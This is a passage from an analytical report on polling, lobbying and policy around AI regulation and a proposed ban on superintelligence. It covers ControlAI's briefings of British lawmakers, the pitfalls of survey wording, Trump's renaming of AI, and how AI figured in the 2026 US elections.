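That phrase is close to Burnham's, and it leaves the same question open. A government can promise human control and keep building more powerful systems as fast as it can, as long as it claims to control them. This may be why leaders who disagree about a ban can accept similar words. Chinese legislators and officials rarely disagree with the leadership in public, so official statements are weak evidence of what they think.

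### What ControlAI's briefings show

ControlAI has tried to persuade British politicians one at a time. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that she led for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126 in person, and staff attended the rest. About 42% of the briefings were for MPs, 35% for peers and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

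At first, parliamentary staff and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but by February 2026 over 100 politicians had supported one. García Martínez found that a politician's party affected meetings less than other factors, such as whether the politician had studied computer science. This suggests that opinion at Westminster hasn't yet divided along party lines, though the evidence is a campaigner's impressions rather than a count.

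The statement said that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and called on Britain to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI. Labour's manifesto had already promised such regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without going beyond it. The statement did not call for a ban, and ControlAI raised the case for one in later conversations, so journalists who describe all these signatories as supporters of a ban overstate what they signed.

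The main outside assessment of ControlAI's campaign, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is only partly independent. Its co-author lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. The authors disclose this and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They count 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. About three staff members did this work, starting with no contacts in Parliament.

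The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts it among the fastest. That ranking depends partly on whether peers are counted as well as MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, won over 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months, since its Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two Houses. The ranking also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make the period 20 months. However, the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a cause that newspapers had covered for years, while hardly any legislator had heard of ControlAI's subject.

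Companies have much better access to ministers. The assessment found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its allies over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI. The assessment notes that this isn't a fair comparison, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers. But the difference in access may help explain why a campaign can collect a hundred signatures while the government's position hardly changes.

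ControlAI also works in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. After that, there were several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence and a new campaign to prohibit its development, lgonza reports. The campaign asks for more than the British statement did, but lgonza doesn't say how many lawmakers have joined it. In the United States, the group briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices.

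### Why signatures don't measure a parliament

According to the assessment, ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. The 125 signatories would be 8.9% of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the size of Westminster alone, but 32 of them sit elsewhere. The 93 at Westminster are 6.6% of that total.

Even the corrected figure is not an estimate of support. Judging from the number of meetings and the signing rate, perhaps 60 members at Westminster heard the case and didn't sign. Nobody knows how the other 1,250 or so would have answered, so true support could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of them would sign, to about 96%, if all of them would.

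The 48.5% signing rate is not a reliable estimate for the whole Parliament, because politicians who accept a meeting about extinction from AI are probably more worried or curious about it than those who ignore the email. The signatures are also not independent. García Martínez writes that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues. Friends tend to think alike, so recruiting this way makes the sample less representative.

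Other pressures lower the number. British ministers must publicly support government policy, so a minister who privately favored a ban couldn't sign the September letter. An MP might also agree with the whole letter but refuse on principle to sign campaign statements.

A survey would avoid most of these problems. If researchers asked 150 randomly chosen MPs in confidence, and all of them answered, the margin of error would be about 7 points. They could also offer MPs the same choices that the public had in 2025, from "never" to "as quickly as possible", to find out whether MPs are more or less cautious than the public.

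### Laws on enhancement

Legislators have mostly regulated enhancement through laws written for other purposes. The strictest of these laws cover editing embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. In the United States, Congress added a provision to a spending bill in December 2015 and kept renewing it. The provision bars the Food and Drug Administration from acknowledging any application for a trial that uses embryos with heritable changes. The law treats such an application as never received, so the trial can't legally begin. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the provision, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

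This provision blocks edits to prevent a fatal disease as well as edits to raise intelligence, though it is not a criminal ban. Pew's international survey found broad support for editing a baby's genes to treat disease but little for doing so to raise intelligence. The American rule therefore matches public opinion on enhancement but is stricter on disease than the public is.

Many other countries directly prohibit heritable genome editing. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. Heritable editing has been a crime in Canada since 2004, punishable by up to ten years in prison. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in its 2021 criminal code, after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that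 he had helped create the first gene-edited babies.

The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, is one of the few laws that exclude enhancement as such. It permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim isn't to alter descendants. Under this rule, a healthy adult couldn't legally have a gene edit to improve memory, even if no child would inherit it. Britain and Germany have not joined the treaty.

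Rules on brain implants are looser. American regulators approve an implant for a stated medical use, but doctors may use it for other purposes they think appropriate. A device approved for memory loss could therefore reach healthy people without any legislature voting on enhancement. The European Union goes a little further, applying its medical device rules to some brain stimulation equipment sold for non-medical purposes.

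Newer laws mainly protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and data collected from it. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. These laws partly address the fear in Pew's focus groups that companies or hackers would get into people's brains, but not the fear that people with better brains would dominate everyone else.

### Enhanced people and political power

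None of these laws addresses whether an enhanced person may vote, hold office or have more authority than others. Chile came closest. The Neurorights Foundation, which advised legislators there, includes fair access to mental augmentation among the rights it wants governments to recognize, but the constitutional amendment left it out. Even that right would only determine who could get an implant, not what its owner could do in government.

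Existing election law already determines whether enhanced people can run for some offices. The US Constitution sets age, citizenship and residence qualifications for Congress. In *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that states can't add to them, and its reasoning suggests that Congress can't either. Barring people with memory implants from Congress would probably require a constitutional amendment, so enhanced candidates could run long before legislators had debated the matter.

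Extra votes for people with greater abilities have a closer precedent in Britain, where many graduates could vote once where they lived and again for a university seat until Parliament ended the practice in 1948. Supporters defended those seats partly by arguing that educated voters brought something valuable to Parliament. A proposal to give enhanced citizens extra votes would revive that argument, but no national legislature appears to have considered one.

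## How far the answers can be trusted

Polls on advanced AI are fairly reliable about which way opinion leans, but much less so about how many people hold a particular view. In 2023, support for a six-month pause in AI development ranged from 51% to 69% in polls taken within two weeks of each other, depending largely on how pollsters presented the pause. Results vary even more when respondents have to judge something they have rarely thought about, such as the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

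### Opinions on a law that doesn't exist

In 1978, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, the share fell to about a tenth or less. The Washington Post repeated the question in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion. The share rose to 53% when the interviewer said that President Clinton, or Republicans in Congress, wanted the act repealed.

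These answers contain some information. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about real but obscure bills and argued that people guess what a bill is about from its name, then apply a general outlook such as trust in government. Someone who supports a ban on "AI-enhanced humans" may likewise be expressing a feeling about technology or big companies. That feeling is real but a poor guide to how the person would react to a detailed bill.

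In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the pattern of changes suggested that under a fifth of the sample had real, stable opinions and the rest answered as if at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of this instability came from vague questions, which even a person with a firm view could answer differently on different days.

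John Zaller's account, published in 1992, falls between the two. He argued that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer with whichever come to mind first. A person may believe both that AI could cure cancer and that it could escape control. If the previous question was about medicine, the thought about cancer is more likely to determine the answer. On this view, the person has no single true opinion for the pollster to uncover. Zaller's account also helps explain why a few comments about AI shifted opinions in Margalit and Raviv's study.

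Questions about extinction show how loosely formed some of these opinions are. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes two 2023 polls on the probability that AI will cause human extinction by about the end of the century. The median answer was 1% in a poll by the firm Public First and 15% in the other. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, so respondents with no idea may have picked something near the middle of the list.

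The think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated from this survey that 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. In a YouGov poll that month that set no time limit, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

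Elsey and Moss also point out that "concerned" is ambiguous. A respondent could mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they often worry about it. When Elsey and Moss instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. In September 2026, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. They may likewise not be very worried day to day, though worry has probably grown since 2023.

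### The pull of "agree"

To measure agreement bias, researchers give one random half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If wording didn't matter, the share agreeing with the statement would equal the share disagreeing with its opposite. In a 1999 review of survey methods, the psychologist Jon Krosnick averaged ten such studies and found that 52% agreed with a statement while 42% disagreed with its opposite. A ten-point difference can turn a minority into a majority, but it is too small to explain a gap like the one between the AIMS survey and Immordino and colleagues' experiment.

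Researchers can cancel some of the bias toward agreeing by using statements both for and against a policy. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI with two statements in favor and one against. If the bias raises agreement equally with each, reversing the scores on the opposing statement cancels the bias from one of the other two, which leaves a third of the bias in the average. Their three statements about bans were all in favor, so that average keeps all of the bias. Comparing the two averages would somewhat overstate support for bans relative to support for slowing AI.

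Asking people whether they support a statement, instead of whether they agree with it, still gives them only one idea to accept or reject. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities tested both wordings on the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It found that 59% agreed with the statement and 58% supported it. A question with a real alternative, such as spending the effort on nuclear war instead, would be a tougher test.

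### "Pause", "ban" and "not allow"

In April 2023, pollsters repeatedly asked about a temporary pause, just after an open letter called for one. The last column of the table excludes people who took neither side.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | A message in favor of the pause | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll | A version with a short statement of opposition | 60% | 21% | 74% |
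| Rethink Priorities | A more neutral version, with the views of technology leaders who opposed the pause | 51% | 25% | 67% |

The opposing argument seems to account for little of this. YouGov tried three versions in its second poll, only one of which mentioned any opposition, and support stayed between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities also used a different sample and said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000. Support exceeded opposition by at least two to one in every version, so a politician could rely on the direction of the result, but whether the pause had a narrow or a large majority depended on the pollster.

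Fewer people support stronger measures. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 72% wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI. 62% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. At least 33% of these voters wanted to go slowly but did not support a legally enforced pause. In Public First's March 2023 poll, 24% thought banning new research into AI was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

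The word "ban" may put people off. In a 1940 American experiment, Donald Rugg asked one sample whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 46% said yes. He asked another sample whether the country should allow such speeches, and 62% said no. The two answers have the same legal effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. A pollster would probably find more opposition to building superintelligence by asking whether companies should "be allowed" to build it than by asking whether to ban it.

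"Until proven safe" has a different effect, because it implies that someone will check. In a similar experiment, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had experiences of its own. About 42% of the public supported the project when the description didn't mention safeguards, compared with 48% when it included safeguards and 21% when it said there were none. People who read nothing about safeguards answered much more like those who were promised them, so many may assume that someone responsible is in charge. If they assume the same about superintelligence, answers to a neutral question will overstate how acceptable they would find an unsupervised project.

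How a poll describes AI can even reverse the result. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected more good than harm from it, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth interviewed by telephone and Rethink Priorities online, and their answer options differed, so the difference can't be attributed to the description alone. A computer that thinks for itself is close to what polls on superintelligence describe, so opinion on today's AI and opinion on superintelligence may be poor guides to each other.

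Campaigners use the same techniques deliberately. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that data centers bring jobs and help America compete with China. A reply that combined support for more building with a call for tech companies to pay their fair share finished 44 points ahead, while one that called for slowing or stopping construction finished only 4 points ahead. The second reply also included an attack on billionaires, so the two differed in more than their position on construction. Still, advocates of a ban on superintelligence would have to answer the same argument about China.

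### Who pays for the poll

Several pollsters used the same statement about extinction as a global priority, which also allows a rough test of whether a poll's sponsor affects its results. In YouGov's own poll in June 2023, 55% agreed with it and 18% disagreed. In the poll YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute seven weeks later, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points between samples of these sizes.

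The sponsor could have gotten the higher figure without rigging the poll. The institute's poll surveyed voters rather than all adults, and it also asked about AI causing a catastrophe and threatening the human race. If those questions came first, they would have made people think of those dangers before answering, as Zaller's account predicts. News during those seven weeks could also have contributed.

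Sponsors can also choose what to publish. AI Impacts warns that some organizations on its list may decide whether to release a survey based on the results. Readers can check a question for leading wording only if the sponsor publishes it.

### People who choose to answer

Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46% of readers who answered its poll wanted to stop AI development immediately, 30% wanted to delay it until there were safeguards, and 9% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The poll had 1,787 responses, nearly as many as the Future of Life Institute's national poll, but they came from readers of a science site who saw an article about AI endangering humanity and chose to answer. By comparison, 30% chose a temporary stop in Quinnipiac's national poll of September 2026.

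A large number of votes doesn't make an online poll representative. Before renaming AI, President Trump asked his followers on two social networks to choose between three new names. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reports that "Extreme Intelligence" got 38% of more than 64,000 votes on Truth Social but 27.8% of more than 226,000 votes on X. If both polls had been random samples of the same population, their results would rarely have differed by more than half a point. The actual gap was about 10 points because different people use the two sites.

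Opt-in panels have a milder version of this problem, and some of their members answer carelessly or dishonestly to collect payment. Roser (2026) gives an extreme example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a probability sample.

Respondents who say yes to everything distort the figures for rare opinions most. If one respondent in ten does this, a view held by 60% of the others will show up as 64%, but a view held by 3% of the others will show up as nearly 13%. Small shares from volunteer panels, such as the tenth of Germans who didn't reject letting AI decide in politicians' place, could be much too high for this reason alone.

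### Answers that cost nothing

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do. Economists have measured it by asking some people what they would pay for something and making others pay for it. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 such studies in 2005 and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35, though in some studies it was far higher. This bias is another reason to expect that fewer than 53% of people would actually adopt the technologies in Immordino and colleagues' experiment.

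The bias can also exaggerate resistance to a feared technology. In an experiment published in 2004, Charles Noussair and colleagues had French shoppers bid real money for food. Surveys at the time found widespread opposition to genetically modified ingredients, but only 35% of the shoppers refused to buy modified food at any price. Another 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and the rest didn't mind it or preferred it. Some of the 78% of Americans who told Pew they wouldn't want a brain chip might similarly change their minds if their colleagues had one.

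Policy questions rarely mention trade-offs, and respondents face no consequences for supporting or opposing a ban on superintelligence in a poll. A real ban might slow medical research or lower share prices, while allowing superintelligence might put people's jobs or lives at risk.

Conjoint experiments matched real decisions well in a demanding test. Some Swiss towns used to hold secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) showed Swiss respondents invented applicants with the same kinds of features and compared the results with the old votes. The features had similar effects in both, including the large disadvantage for applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia, which respondents might have been embarrassed to reveal. The results were closest to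 the real votes when respondents compared two applicants side by side.

Lundgren and Tallberg used the same side-by-side format to ask about AI rules, which is a reason to trust their finding that people care more about safety than about who writes the rules. But the Swiss respondents knew what an immigrant is and lived in a country where votes on immigrants' applications were familiar. The Swiss test also validated only the estimates of how much each feature matters, not the overall share of applicants that voters would accept.

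### AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

President Trump followed through on renaming AI. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported his announcement on September 22, and a week later he issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which includes email spam filters. Federal documents therefore use the term for nearly all AI, whereas polls have used it for a system that outperforms the best human experts.

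A change in what people understand by "superintelligence" could create a false trend. Suppose 58% of people oppose building superintelligence when they understand it in the strong sense, and 25% oppose building the kind of AI they already use. If a third of respondents began to understand the word in the second sense, measured opposition would fall to 47% although nobody had changed their mind. In repeated polls about AI in general, measured opposition could rise if pollsters adopted the new name. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) quotes the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé, who thinks "super" sounds far more worrying than "artificial".

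The word could also become a sign of party loyalty. Trump has called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy, while California's governor, a Democrat, has ordered state agencies to keep using the term. If Republicans start hearing "super intelligence" as the president's phrase, some will approve of it for that reason, as respondents did with an imaginary law once a party had taken a position on it.

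The new name, "super intelligence", hasn't caught on so far. Charles (2026), in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, reported in late November that people in every state still searched for "artificial intelligence" more often. Federal agencies mix the two terms, and the order doesn't bind companies or private pollsters. Pollsters can keep their results comparable over time by describing the technology in every question. They could also use each term with a random half of respondents for a few rounds, which would show how much of any change in the answers comes from the term used.

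### What survives a change of wording

Roser made the best case against dismissing all these polls. He collected five American surveys from 2026 that used probability samples and asked about AI in different ways. More people were negative than positive in every one. In an Ipsos survey in October, for example, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

The share giving each answer still depended on the options offered. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, leaving only 9% who said they were more excited than concerned. In 2023, two polls with different wordings had even produced opposite results. The agreement in 2026 suggests that opinion has become more settled as more people have used AI, although Roser's stricter choice of surveys would also make the results more consistent.

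A change in wording probably explains little of the rise in concern about AI in Pew Research Center's surveys. In 2021, Pew described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech, and 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited. Roser notes that Pew later dropped this description but still treats the results as one series. The share was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and between 50% and 52% in every year since. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, after the 2021 wording, so it probably reflects the arrival of ChatGPT and similar systems.

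This is evidence that Americans have real views on AI, but it doesn't settle what they think of superintelligence, because all five questions were about AI in general.

### Opinions after people have learned more

In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers the same questions before and after a day or more of balanced briefings, sessions with experts and small-group discussions. Eight such polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s show how far opinions on an unfamiliar technology can move. On average, the share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

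In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta applied the method to AI, bringing together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, mainly to discuss how chatbots should behave. By the end, majorities accepted chatbots that resemble humans and draw on past conversations, provided that users know about it. Meta sells chatbots and helped organize the event, so the results should be read with caution. Still, the participants' preference for allowing the technology with conditions resembles what ordinary polls find about more powerful AI.

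Deliberation shows what people might think if they knew more, not what voters think now. Most voters will never spend a weekend discussing superintelligence, and will hear about it from campaigns that aren't trying to be balanced. Organizers would also struggle to write a neutral briefing when experts disagree about whether anyone could control such a system. Ordinary polls on the subject would deserve less weight if opinions moved a lot during the weekend, though the sceptics would have a weaker case if opinions hardly moved.

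### Language models as respondents

Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as particular kinds of people would, which is much cheaper than interviewing those people. Lisa Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that an early model could reproduce many differences between American political groups. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's average answers were close to those in a major election survey, but that its answers varied too little and changed with small edits to the prompt. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) combines this approach with interviews of real participants, in which a chatbot asks open questions one at a time.

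Simulated answers are especially doubtful on superintelligence and enhanced rulers, because models learn from what people have written and most people haven't written about either. The companies that train these models also have a stake in the results. Simulations may help spot confusing questions before a survey starts, but they can't measure opinions the public hasn't formed yet.

### A checklist for polls on future technology

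- **What did respondents think they were judging?** Look for the description they read, not just the name in the headline.
- **Could they say they had no opinion?** If not, some of the answers are probably guesses.
- **What else could they choose?** Support for a ban means little until people have also seen a serious alternative to it.
- **How did they get into the sample?** A large number of volunteers is still a group of volunteers.
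- **Who paid, and what came before the question?** The full questionnaire matters more than the sponsor's summary. Pew Research Center, for example, publishes its exact wording and shows which answers it presents in random order.
- **Did the question mention a cost?** Expect support to fall once opponents start talking about one.
- **Has anyone found the same thing with different words?** Until someone has, trust the direction of the result more than the percentage.

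## When public opinion changes policy

A majority in a poll doesn't oblige a government to act. British ministers refused to back a ban on superintelligence although most British adults had told YouGov they supported one. Voters elect parties with positions on dozens of subjects, and legislators decide which questions come to a vote.

A popular position can lose a party votes. Suppose 640 of 1,000 voters want a party to oppose superintelligence, but only 10 of them would switch parties over it. Another 200 want it built, and 20 of those would switch because their jobs depend on AI. A party that sides with the majority gains at most 10 votes and could lose up to 20.

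### The public as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that people judge policy against what they already have. In his model,

$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

where *P\** is the amount of policy the public would like at time *t*, *P* is the amount it is getting, and *R* is how much more it wants. If government supplies more and *P\** stays the same, *R* falls. In 1980 more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defense. By 1984, after President Reagan's military build-up, fewer than one in five did.

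On this account, we should expect the growing demand for AI regulation, since governments have supplied little of it. A first serious law would probably reduce that demand, even if people stayed just as worried about AI. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence have some reason to fear this, because a licensing law might satisfy many of their current supporters. It wouldn't satisfy the three in ten who want superintelligence never built. But the model fits spending, which goes up or down by degrees, better than a ban, and it applies only if people notice what the government has done.

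### Whose opinion counts

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy from 1981 to 2002. They compared whether each change happened within four years with the views of middle-income Americans, the views of Americans richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups. When they considered all three together, middle-income opinion made almost no difference. The chance of adoption stayed near 30% whether few or many middle-income Americans were in favor. As support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%. Interest groups also had a clear influence.

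Critics reanalyzed the same data. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued that when two groups' opinions are this similar, the statistical method can easily miss the influence of one of them. He also noted that the model explains very little of the variation in what governments did.

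Gilens answers that middle-income people have no power of their own if they get what they want only when richer people want it too. That seems right, but it matters less on AI, where the two groups mostly lean the same way. In the seven-country experiment, the most and least advantaged people differed only modestly on safety. Organized interests are a more likely obstacle to AI rules than disagreement between income groups.

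### Salience

Governments tend to follow opinion more closely on subjects that people notice. Page and Robert Shapiro studied 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and about 90% of the time when opinion had shifted by 20 points or more. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) looked at 39 policies in the American states and found that state law matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on subjects that had received a lot of news coverage.

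Part of this link may run the other way, since politicians publicize subjects they already plan to act on. Still, salience plausibly matters, because a lobbyist can weaken a technical rule much more easily when nobody is watching than in the week after an accident.

### Nuclear power

After the March 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, GlobeScan, polling for the BBC, found that 90% of Germans and 83% of French people opposed building new reactors. Those totals include people who would have kept existing plants running, so the two publics may have been less alike than the figures suggest. Even so, the two countries' policies differed much more than their public opinion did. Germany closed its last reactor in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and plans to build more reactors.

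In GlobeScan's 2005 poll, 73% of Germans already opposed new nuclear reactors, yet in 2010 Chancellor Merkel's government extended the life of the old ones. The Fukushima accident put nuclear power on the front pages two weeks before an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for 58 years. The Greens took the premiership. Three months later, the German parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by 2022.

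German elections give the Greens seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so Merkel's party could lose power to them. The French system left the Greens with only a few seats. The French government had also started its main reactor program in 1974 without a vote in parliament. French Greens gained some leverage in 2012, when the Socialists needed allies, and this led to a 2015 law to cut nuclear power to half of French electricity. Later governments postponed the target, and parliament then dropped it.

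A referendum can let even a tiny majority decide policy. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected opening the country's first nuclear plant, which had already been built and has never operated.

Most Americans favored building more nuclear plants until the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but the industry was already in trouble by then because electricity demand was growing more slowly and costs were rising. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Someone who looked only at the polls and the empty order books of 1985 would have given public opinion too much credit for stopping nuclear power.

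The salience account fits nuclear power best, and institutions determined how much salience could change policy. Opinion may also have reacted against policy, as the thermostatic model predicts. When Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023, 59% of Germans told the broadcaster ARD that this was wrong. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy expensive, which gave people another reason to reconsider nuclear power.

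### Genetically modified crops

Americans and Europeans had similar doubts about genetically modified (GM) food but opposite policies. In the European Union's 2010 survey, 59% disagreed that GM food was safe for their health. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of Americans called it generally unsafe. By then, American farmers grew GM varieties on about 90% of their corn and soybean land, while Europe had very little GM farmland outside Spain.

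The timing helps explain the difference. In March 1996 British ministers, who had insisted that beef was safe, admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The first GM soybeans reached Europe a few months later. Supermarkets competing for nervous customers removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, which required no new law. Several governments then blocked approvals, and the EU authorized no new GM crop between late 1998 and 2004.

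American regulators decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval, before most people had heard of them, so opponents had to overturn an existing policy. They concentrated on labels, which about nine in ten Americans wanted. In September 2012 a poll found 61% of California voters in favor of a ballot measure requiring them. Food and pesticide companies then led a campaign against the measure that spent about $46 million, roughly five times what supporters spent, and 51% voted no. Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law in 2014. Two years later Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule, which lets companies put the information behind a scannable code.

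Gilens and Page's account fits the American case well. Support for labels was broad, but much of it disappeared once a well-funded campaign talked about food prices. Most polls on AI safety laws, like California's label polls in September, measure support before such a campaign has had its effect.

### How much AI mattered in November 2026

The elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Before the vote, AI safety groups and critics of the technology companies said AI was a big issue, while industry-backed groups said it wasn't. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collect the polls, which seem to support both sides.

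| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Most important issue, in the voter's own words (*New York Times*/Siena) | Under 0.5% said AI or data centers |
| Most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% said AI |
| Most important of 15 issues (TrueDot.ai) | 3% said data centers |
| Importance of AI data centers to the vote (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% said "crucial" |
| Importance of AI and data centers to the vote (NBC exit poll) | 56% said a crucial or major factor |

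The libertarian magazine Reason drew on exit polls for a piece titled *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But NBC's respondents could rate every issue highly, and on average they called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. Government corruption got that rating from 90%, the cost of living from 89%, the war in Iran from 74%, immigration enforcement from 73%, and AI and data centers from 56%.

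TrueDot.ai tested the effect of question wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap itself hard to dismiss.

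Voters can rank an issue last and still want action on it. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Legislators are therefore unlikely to offend many voters by regulating AI, though for now they probably won't lose many by doing nothing either.

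A small group of voters can still have influence if they care enough about an issue. Brad Carson, who leads the safety network Public First, argues that politics means "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to abortion and gun safety, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but can swing elections. None of these polls shows that AI has a similarly committed group of voters yet.

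### What the campaign money bought

Most of the AI money in the election came through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, much as food companies wanted for labels. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic. A third camp attacked candidates it linked to the industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) calls this camp AI populists.

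By Gage's figures, AI-focused super PACs from the safety and populist groups outspent those from groups favoring light regulation, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. A leading AI company helped fund the push for stricter rules. Gilens and Page's findings are a poor guide here, because an interest group has less influence when a rival group is spending against it.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the night's results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

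Public First's own results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that party mattered far more than AI policy in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage names four Democrats the group supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. If voters had been choosing on AI safety, the Republicans backed by AI safety money should have done better.

The populists claimed a perfect record because all 11 of their targets lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both of their groups' lists, so the 11 targets were 10 people, nine of them Republicans. Only the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is hard to explain by the national swing.

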